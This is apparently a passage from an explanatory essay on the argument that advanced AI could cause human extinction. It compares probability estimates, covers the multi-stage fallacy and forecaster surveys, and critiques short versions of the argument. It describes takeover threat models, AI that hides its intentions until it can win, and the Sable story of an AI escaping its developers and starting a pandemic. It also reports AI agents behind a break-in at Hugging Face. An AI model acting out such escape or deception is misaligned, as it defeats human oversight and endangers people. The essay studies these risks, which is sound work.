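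Carlsmith and Soares disagree least about the first premise, that the technology will arrive, for which Soares's estimate is 1.3 times Carlsmith's. His estimate is 2.7 times Carlsmith's for the second premise and nearly five times for the third, so the largest part of the gap comes from whether people could contain dangerous systems already in use. Carlsmith expects years of useful experience with such systems before any could take over, whereas Soares expects AI to pass quickly from doing limited damage to being able to kill everyone.

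Soares also tried the six-premise version and got about 69%. His beliefs hadn't changed, but dividing the same story into more steps lowered his answer by eight percentage points.

### How the number of steps changes the answer

Small differences in confidence about each step become large differences in the total when the probabilities are multiplied. With four steps at 50% each, the total is about 6%. At 70% each it is 24%, and at 95% each it is 81%. Someone who gives each step 70% and someone who gives each step 95% would both call every step "likely", but only the second would expect disaster.

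The next table extends the calculation to six steps, as in Carlsmith's argument, and to nine, as in the short argument with its unstated steps included.

| Probability of each step | Four steps | Six steps | Nine steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 24% | 12% | 4% |
| 95% | 81% | 74% | 63% |

Soares calls the resulting mistake the multi-stage fallacy. People who want to seem reasonable avoid extreme probabilities, so they give each step something near 50%. Multiplying *n* such probabilities gives roughly 1 in 2^*n*, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspects that the multi-step format accounts for much of it.

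Carlsmith himself had warned about this bias, but he points out that some predictions do require many things to happen, such as someone winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark eats them. Describing that as a single event shouldn't make it seem more likely. He thinks an argument should be divided where its real uncertainties are, and that this one needs at least about three premises.

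Readers can check for the fallacy by splitting a step and seeing whether the total changes. Someone who gives a step 40% and then splits it in two should choose figures that still multiply to about 40%, such as 60% and 67%. If they give each part 50%, they get 25% for the step and have to decide which answer they believe. Soares's own totals of 77% and 69% fail this test slightly, and he thinks the true figure is higher than both.

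### Disaster as the chain, or survival as the chain

In Carlsmith's calculation, disaster requires every step in a series to happen, so humanity is safe if any one of them fails. Bensinger and Soares think it is survival that requires many things to happen. In the MIRI essay, Bensinger quotes Jack Rabuck, who noticed this difference while listening to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interview Yudkowsky. Patel kept calling the prediction of human extinction "wild", as though it needed a long series of events to go a particular way. Yudkowsky thought that most paths led to extinction and that survival needed such a series.

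In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) lists what he thinks has to go right. A leading organisation must know a way to use AI that stops other AI from destroying the world, and have time to carry it out. Researchers must foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it. Managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under enormous pressure, and the technology must not be leaked. He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

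His reply to Carlsmith gives a simpler example. Suppose humanity must have three things to avoid disaster: at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a research culture that handles the problem competently (60%). The chance of getting all three is 22.5%, which leaves a 77.5% chance of disaster.

Uncertainty about the links therefore lowers the estimated chance of disaster in one calculation and raises it in the other. Someone with no idea about any of four links might give each of them 50%. The chance of disaster is then about 6% if all four links are needed for disaster, and about 94% if all four are needed for survival. Soares advises working out both chains and then reconciling them, since the chances of disaster and survival have to add up to 100%.

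Carlsmith found the advice helpful but doubted that survival requires all three things in the example. The problem might be easy enough for a mediocre research community to solve, or people might need less than 20 years. If humanity had a 30% chance of surviving without all three, its overall chance would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46%, about twice the original 22.5%.

Soares accepts part of this for his longer list. A very good technical solution might make up for bad management, and a civilisation able to solve one of the problems is more likely to solve the others. The chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the separate chances. He still expects humanity to fail the requirements together, because he thinks it is generally bad at this kind of thing. A reader who posts as titotal objected that the list leaves unstated one of its most important premises, that an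 early rogue AI would win. If such an AI would probably lose, people could fail several of Soares's requirements and try again.

The short argument fits the chain of disaster, because its conclusion needs all nine steps. But preventing a step is harder than it sounds. If one company refuses to build dangerous AI, the first step still happens if a rival builds it a year later. Bensinger and Soares can therefore accept the chain of disaster and still argue that each step is very likely.

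Bensinger concedes that describing survival as a chain of steps that must all go right is not "a knock-down argument" for a high probability of doom. NASA usually launches its rockets successfully, even though each launch also depends on many things going right. If a rocket had 1,000 essential parts and each worked 99.99% of the time, about 90% of launches would succeed. However, engineers reach that reliability by testing parts and learning from rockets that blow up, which MIRI thinks people won't be able to do with superintelligence.

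A footnote to his essay records an argument between Yudkowsky and Aryeh Englander about the further uncertainty of whether Yudkowsky's whole picture is right. Yudkowsky says that "you can't milk success out of uncertainty", since a rocket is less likely to reach the Moon if its engineers are unsure how rockets work. Englander replies that other well-informed people think the rocket is the wrong comparison, and that giving their views some weight should lower the estimate of risk. For example, someone who gives 80% weight to a view that implies a 95% risk and 20% weight to one that implies 10% should estimate the risk at 78%.

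Yudkowsky answers that optimists turn up whether or not a problem is solvable, so their existence shows very little. He is right about that, but the quality of their arguments is better evidence. Englander's calculation seems right, and it shows why doubt about the whole picture lowers a pessimist's estimate less than many people expect. A pessimist at 95% would have to give the optimistic view more than half the weight to get below 50%.

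### Whether anyone would stop it in time

The last unstated step, that nobody stops the AI in time, is the hardest to estimate from technical evidence because it depends on what companies and governments do. Carlsmith expects failures to become more severe, with AI systems perhaps stealing money or seizing infrastructure, and he expects people to respond with recalls, laws and treaties. He notes that accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power, and that people have largely refrained from cloning humans. But a response could come too late if AI improved very fast, if dangerous systems hid their aims, or if safer systems cost so much more that cautious developers fell behind.

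Soares expects people to fail to act on any warning. He calls Covid-19 a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and predicted that governments still wouldn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though only a handful of academics defend it, while AI has far richer defenders. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but he thinks an AI that killed 50 million people before anyone could stop it would lead to research bans and threats of war. Soares agrees that it might, but he expects little time to pass between an AI becoming able to kill 50 million people and becoming able to kill everyone.

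The events of 2026 are a small test of this disagreement. The attack on Hugging Face did far less than a trillion dollars of damage, but costly decisions followed. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In September it paused training of its latest models after further incidents, the Associated Press reported, and it later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. These pauses did "make a dent" in the momentum behind AI research, which Soares had predicted a warning probably wouldn't do.

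Their effect was small, however. Ten days after announcing the August pause, OpenAI began training the model that later solved more than 100 open mathematical problems. Competition also weakened an earlier promise. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

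People in the industry have also asked for restraint. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in September called "We Must Pace the Frontier", and employees wrote a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Delaying a product is a much bigger sacrifice than writing an essay or a letter, so the pauses are better evidence of what companies will do.

Governments have mostly made agreements that nobody can enforce. On September 29, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, and Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI. A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and begin a dialogue, with another exchange due by November. In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence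 Force". New York has gone further with a binding law on the most advanced AI, which takes effect in January 2027, but a state can't stop developers in other countries.

This record makes it harder to claim that society won't respond at all. But the short argument requires only that the response be too weak or too late, and nobody has yet agreed to a limit that would hold when a rival was about to pull ahead. If a company obeyed such a limit at a large cost, and outsiders could check that it had, that would be much better evidence than this record that people could stop a dangerous project.

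### What experts and forecasters estimate

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response in the near future, so the estimate would not apply if governments halted development. Even one person's estimates can vary widely with the question and the audience. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whom MIRI quotes, said that if he were advising governments, he would tell them there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. In 2024, he said he actually thought the existential threat was more than 50%.

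Surveys of AI researchers produce lower figures than MIRI's. When AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the question's wording.

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 tournament that is the most elaborate comparison of experts and forecasters. In it, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. The median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Those figures cover every cause, including nuclear war and engineered diseases. The two groups differed most over AI. A reader's comment on the announcement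 puts the superforecasters' figure for extinction caused by AI at 0.38%.

That is about a thirteenth of Carlsmith's original 5%, but Carlsmith also counts a future in which AI permanently rules over living humans, which a forecast of extinction excludes.

The answer format can affect estimates even more than the definition does. In a related survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when answering in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than in percentages. A difference that large would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million. One of the institute's employees thought the effect was probably smaller for experts, who had already considered the subject, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. Until somebody tests this, there is some reason to doubt small percentages from any group.

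The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Just over half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been more open to strange-sounding risks than those who left.

### Why debate changes so few estimates

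The tournament paid people for persuading others, but few participants changed their minds. Several later blamed the format, in which they exchanged written comments. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another suspected that strong team identities made people stubborn. The result is therefore better evidence about slow written debates than about whether the arguments could persuade anybody.

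The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 of 172 questions to come due. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, so these results don't clearly show which group to trust. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given it 24.6%. Superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%.

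Across all the questions, though, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and accuracy had no clear relationship with how much existential risk a person expected. The mathematics competition result gives sceptics a reason to raise their estimate if it was low because they expected slow progress. It gives much less reason to those who doubted that capable AI would seek power, or that it would win.

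Some of the disagreement is about when a catastrophe might happen. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. A constant risk of 0.1% a year would come to about 7% by 2100 but 63% over 1,000 years. Bensinger's tweet has no deadline, so a person could accept it and still assign a small probability to a catastrophe this century.

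People also start from different views of what AI is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two clusters, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at STEM research than the best human scientists, which is close to the threshold Bensinger uses. Only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind the short argument's fourth claim.

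Some of the others may know the idea by another name, and someone could learn the term and still reject the idea. But an expert who has never considered why AI with harmless-sounding goals might want power hasn't properly assessed the fourth claim, so that expert's low estimate is weak evidence against it. The two pictures also affect several steps at once. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will doubt that it has goals of its own, that it would seek power and that people would struggle to switch it off, while someone who thinks of it as an agent will find all three likely. Because the steps are multiplied together, this one difference leads to very different final probabilities.

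## Stating the argument briefly without losing a step

Most people who hear that AI could end humanity probably hear it in a sentence or two. Readers have to guess whatever the author of a short version leaves out, and those who guess differently end up debating different arguments.

### The short versions in use

There are several other short versions of the argument besides Bensinger's two sentences. In the same MIRI essay, Bensinger quotes an even more basic one by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI. Mowshowitz thinks that once the intelligence that matters is no longer human, "most of the outcomes are existentially bad by my values". He adds that someone can reject many of the detailed assumptions and still see this.

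Yudkowsky has written two brief statements of the argument. The more famous is his line that AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". It comes from his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008), where it follows a description of an AI that already has nanotechnology and can rearrange the solar system. People usually quote the line without that description, which explains how the AI became so powerful.

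His other version answers the economist Bryan Caplan, who had asked why some people find one imagined disaster so much more compelling than the rest. Yudkowsky (2016), in *So Far*, asked which of four claims Caplan denied:

- An intelligent AI can have any goal, so AI is not automatically nice.
- AI with almost any goal would want resources, and would hide its intentions until it was nearly certain to win.
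- AI might gain ability very rapidly, or end up far ahead of people.
- Unfriendly AI is therefore a critical problem to solve.

He also argued that the problem would be hard, comparing it to launching a rocket, sending a probe to Neptune and designing a code that clever opponents can't break.

Other writers compare AI to a new species. Stuart Russell calls his version the gorilla problem, because gorillas have only as much of a future as humans allow them. According to the Cato Institute's review of his book *Human Compatible*, he asks whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy among much more intelligent machines. Carlsmith reduces the argument to one premise, that AGI would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary." He often uses this version when he has only two sentences, though he calls it "very far from airtight logic".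 Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* expands the argument into four premises: people will build superintelligent AI, it will pursue large-scale goals of its own, those goals will conflict with ours, and it will gain control of humanity's future.

Three further versions are for the general public or policymakers. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (May 2023) is a single sentence calling for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI's *The Problem* makes five points: AI progress won't stop at human level, superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, those goals will very likely be wrong, wrong goals would be deadly, and aggressive policy could prevent the disaster. The shortest version is the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

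The table compares these versions with the nine steps that the full argument needs.

| Version | What it includes | What it leaves out | Objection it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger's two sentences | Superior science, decisive advantage, no known way to aim AI, seeking resources | Who builds it, why it has goals, how people die, why nobody stops it | A machine can answer science questions without wanting anything |
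| Mowshowitz's version | Most futures shaped by non-human intelligence are bad | How AI would come to shape the future, why people couldn't aim it | "Most" depends on how you count outcomes |
| The atoms line | AI has other uses for what people are made of | How AI gets its goals and its power | There are plenty of atoms elsewhere |
| *So Far* | AI isn't automatically nice, seeks resources, may improve rapidly and is hard to aim | Who builds it, why real AI would pursue a goal so single-mindedly | "Not automatically nice" is a long way from "dangerous" |
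| Carlsmith's two lines | AI will be more powerful than people | What it will want | People get to design this species |
| Ngo's four premises | Superintelligence, goals of its own, conflict with human goals, loss of control | Why developers would fail, how AI would gain control | Careful designers might get the goals right |
| Center for AI Safety's sentence | A priority for action | All nine steps | Why believe there is a risk? |
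| MIRI's five points | Ability beyond human level, goals, wrong goals, deadly results | Why AI would win, why nobody would stop it | Intelligence isn't the same as power |
| The book's title | Building superintelligence kills everyone | Every reason and condition | What if people learned to align it first? |

Several of these authors fill the gaps elsewhere. MIRI, for example, explains at length why it expects AI to win, but someone who reads only the five headings won't see the explanation.

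### How Caplan took a short version apart

A premise that is too weak can draw the objection Caplan made in his reply, *So Far*. He agreed that AI is not automatically nice and that an AI obsessed with making paperclips would have reason to use people's atoms. But he called "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or species, including humanity, is automatically nice. To make the conclusion follow, he suggested a stronger premise, that AI has "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice".

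His repair identifies a real gap. Yudkowsky's first two claims describe what AI could be like and what a single-minded AI would do, but neither gives a reason to expect real AI to be single-minded. A commenter on Yudkowsky's piece rejected both claims because he thought real AI wouldn't pursue a goal in the relevant sense at all.

Caplan found his own repaired premise plausible, but only because he thought governments would build nasty AI on purpose, which scared him no more than nasty governments already did. Yudkowsky was concerned instead that developers might fail to control an AI's goals. If the premise had included that possibility, it would have been harder to accept it while overlooking his concern.

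Caplan also objected to Yudkowsky's word "possibility". Taken literally, the claim is almost impossible to deny, since rapid progress is possible in every scenario, and it tells the reader very little. Caplan asked for a probability and a time frame. A short version doesn't always have room for these, but an author who writes "probably" at least makes a claim that could turn out to be wrong.

Even so, Bensinger's *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* recommends Yudkowsky's piece as a starting point for organising discussion. The piece worked well here because Caplan could say exactly which claims he rejected.

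### Choices in shortening it

Anyone who shortens the argument has to decide whether to describe agents or plans. Bensinger thinks the danger lies in plans, whatever produces them, but his two sentences describe AI "pursuing unintended goals". An AI pursuing goals is much easier to picture than a random draw from all possible plans. But this wording leaves out an AI that only gives advice, and it encourages readers to argue about whether machines can want things. "Pursue goals" is probably still the better wording for a short version, as long as the author is ready to explain that it describes behaviour.

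The choice between extinction and loss of control as the conclusion also matters. Extinction needs no explanation, but loss of control requires less of the AI, and the difficulty of killing everyone doesn't rule it out. Loss of control sounds less serious, since people already let software make many decisions, so Ngo specifies that people would lose the ability to create a valuable future.

Describing what will happen by default takes fewer words than forecasting what will actually happen, because a forecast also has to cover how people will respond. In *So Far*, Yudkowsky describes the destruction of everything people value as the result "if we stay on the present track and nothing else changes". He says that a good outcome wouldn't be extremely surprising, though he would have to learn some new fact to expect one.

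Adding a policy to the argument is riskier, because a reader who accepts every step might still think that a worldwide ban would be impossible to enforce or would do more harm than good. That reader may then reject the whole argument. MIRI lessens this problem by asking first for an "off switch", meaning the ability to find and shut down the most advanced AI projects. Governments could also use it in smaller emergencies, so MIRI hopes it will attract people who oppose a full ban.

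The Center for AI Safety's statement, by contrast, asks for very little and gives no reasons, so it isn't an argument. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), even its introduction was more than twice as long as the statement itself. People who disagree about how AI might cause extinction, or about what governments should do, could all sign it. The statement suits its purpose well, which was to open up discussion and show how many experts were worried.

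### What a missing condition changes

MIRI's *The Problem* claims that if researchers build artificial superintelligence (ASI) "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods", then "the expected outcome is human extinction". Later in the document, a shorter, less careful version of this claim reads "If anyone builds ASI, everyone dies".

The short claim omits the condition about methods and the words "expected outcome". If researchers spent sixty years on alignment and then built a superintelligence that worked as intended, this would refute the short claim but not the careful one, because their methods would no longer resemble today's. The short claim also fits badly with MIRI's policy of halting progress until people can align superintelligence, since waiting would be pointless if building it always killed everyone. MIRI restores the condition soon afterwards,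 but people who repeat the short claim may not.

A similar thing happens when AI Impacts summarises the second-species argument. Ngo defends the claim that "without a concerted effort to prevent it, there's a significant chance" of AI taking control. AI Impacts ends its summary with "Therefore AI will dominate humans", and lists Ngo among those who have discussed the argument favourably.

Someone could accept Ngo's claim and reject the summary. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance of AI taking control if nobody makes a serious effort to prevent it, and a 50% chance that people will make an effort that removes the danger completely. Her overall estimate is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. She agrees that there is a significant chance without an effort, but thinks AI probably won't dominate humans.

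AI Impacts' summary is also open to objections that Ngo's wording avoids. AI Impacts notes that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't seem to dominate them, which is a good objection to the claim that intelligence always brings control. Ngo instead attributes human control to complex societies and advanced technology, which intelligence made possible for humans but not for elephants.

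### Complaints about the 2025 book

The book's main thesis is narrower than its title, covering any superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything remotely like today's understanding. A *Book Review* on the forum LessWrong adds these conditions to the title in square brackets. But the thesis still says that everyone on Earth "will die", without a qualifier like "expected outcome". This is stronger than MIRI's own estimate of over 90%, and the LessWrong reviewer was less confident than Yudkowsky and Soares.

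Kraus accepts that the book makes a vivid case but thinks its thesis is unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before anyone builds superhuman AI. Short versions of the argument often leave out the corresponding steps or state them too confidently.

Kraus objects to the claim that AI would win, arguing that intelligence is not the same as power. The book tells a story about Sable, an AI that escapes its developers, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. Kraus points out that people could have stopped Sable at each obstacle it gets past. Developers could have worried when it began thinking in a language they couldn't interpret, biology laboratories could have had better security, and cheap AI models could have checked its messages and memory for signs of malice.

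Kraus adds that billions of other capable AI systems might resist a takeover. He reports that Yudkowsky and Soares, in their online supplement to the book, answer much as Bensinger does, saying that the systems might cooperate with one another and exclude humans. Kraus replies that alignment wouldn't have to be perfect to prevent cooperation on that scale.

His criticism of what happens in the story before superintelligence is more damaging. Kraus finds it implausible that Sable's developers would do no real safety testing, that hundreds of companies would adopt it uncritically, and that there would be no meaningful regulation. He also finds it implausible that investigators would blame Sable's hacking on humans and that nobody would suspect AI of causing a plague that lasts for years. Since he wrote, investigators have traced a real break-in at Hugging Face to AI agents. This is some evidence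 for his view, though those agents were far less capable than Sable.

The story is only an example, as Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes, so its details can change, but every version of the disaster depends on people responding too little or too late. The authors defend this assumption in the supplement by saying that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus says that such a sweeping claim would need its own book. Companies' short pauses in 2026 support both sides, since people did respond but competition limited the response.

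Other reviewers disagreed about whether the book included the right things. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a forum post, complains that the book puts its thesis in bold type and then fails to argue for it. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* says that roughly the first two-thirds retell a story that circulated on mailing lists and blogs mostly between 2005 and 2008, before AI safety became a large field with a wider range of views. A summary of that story would leave out much of what people have since learned from language models, though the story's age is no reason to think it false. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer replies that most of the public has never heard even the basic case, and notes that 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT.

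The New York Times reviewer mistakenly complained that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't define superintelligence. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that the definition is on page 4. But Kraus quotes its authors both on AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task and on AI that is "smarter than humanity collectively". A system could beat any one person at everything and still lose to eight billion people who divided up the work, so a short version of the argument should make clear which kind of superintelligence is meant.

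The online supplement is the authors' general answer to complaints about missing detail. It has a page for each chapter that answers common questions and gives background they thought inessential to the book. This is a sensible way to write for two audiences, but many readers will never see some of the replies that critics most wanted.

### Whether short versions persuade people

The book became a New York Times bestseller, but sales don't show how many readers it persuaded. The number of people an argument persuades also doesn't show whether it is sound, meaning that its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them.

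To learn which arguments people find compelling, AI Impacts listed ten, each in a few lines with counterarguments, and ran a poll on each one. The list includes AI agents with bad goals, a second species, loss of control because AI is better or faster at making decisions, people who misuse the power AI gives them, dangerous new technologies, systems nobody understands, harmful competition, AI's large effects in general, and the opinions of experts.

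One participant was surprised that expert opinion was the least compelling argument in the poll. Another replied that AI experts had a terrible record of predicting AI, and that their forecasts shifted by 20 years after a slight change in a survey's wording. If other audiences felt the same, this would be a problem for the Center for AI Safety's sentence, which depends almost entirely on who signed it. But readers chose whether to vote, and one commenter described the forum as a community devoted to promoting such arguments. Its members had probably seen most of the ten arguments before, so the poll can't show how a newcomer would react.

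The format caused further problems. One reader wanted to answer in odds, because the same argument shifts people's probabilities by different amounts depending on where they start. If an argument doubles the odds of catastrophe, someone at 50% moves to 67%, but someone at 99% moves only to 99.5%. Another pointed out that the arguments overlap, so readers can't simply add up their effects. AI Impacts gives a similar warning about its list. One participant was worried about AI but thought none of the ten arguments explained why. When someone asked what was missing, one reply included instrumental convergence.

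Polls taken straight after reading also can't show whether a change of mind lasts. The blog Slate Star Codex surveyed its readers again in its *AI Persuasion Followup Survey* (2016). One commenter on it warned against asking certain people not to take a survey, because some will take it anyway and distort the results. It is better to ask everyone at the start whether they took the earlier survey and sort the answers afterwards.

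A more informative test would give each reader one version at random and ask for a probability before reading, immediately after and a month later. Researchers would need nearly 1,600 readers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 50% to 55%. They could also include a version with a necessary step removed. If readers found it just as convincing, that would show that they weren't noticing the gap, and that a version's popularity was no guide to whether its conclusion followed.

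### A version in under 80 words

The following version keeps all nine steps. It describes the default outcome, covers both extinction and loss of control, and recommends no policy.

Someone will probably build AI that is far better than people at science and let it act freely. It will probably pursue lasting goals, and developers aren't on track to control what those goals are. Goals that developers didn't intend probably won't include protecting people, and seizing the resources that people need would help achieve most of them. With better technology, the AI could probably overpower everyone. Unless people learn to control its goals or stop it in time, there is a serious risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control.

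| Clause | What it is for |
|---|---|
| "Someone will probably build" and "let it act freely" | Includes the human decisions, and allows for the chance that people hold back |
| "far better than people at science" | Sets the level of ability, so that today's AI isn't a counterexample |
| "probably pursue lasting goals" | Excludes systems that only answer questions, and agents that stop caring when a job ends |
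| "aren't on track to control which" | Describes the present direction of research without calling the problem insoluble |
| "probably won't protect people" | Covers the chance that an AI turns out kind by luck or from learning human values |
| "most would favour seizing the resources that people need" | Explains why harmless-sounding goals could be deadly, while allowing for modest ones |
| "With better technology, it could probably overpower everyone" | Connects scientific ability to power |
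| "Unless people learn to aim it or stop it in time" | Makes this a warning that people can act on |
| "human extinction or permanent loss of control" | Includes futures in which people survive but never again decide anything important |

The conclusion is worded as a "serious risk" because each step can be probable without the conclusion being probable. Someone who is about 95% sure of each step could replace "there is a serious risk of" with "the likely result is". To turn the warning into a forecast, they would also have to claim that people probably won't learn to aim such AI or stop it in time.
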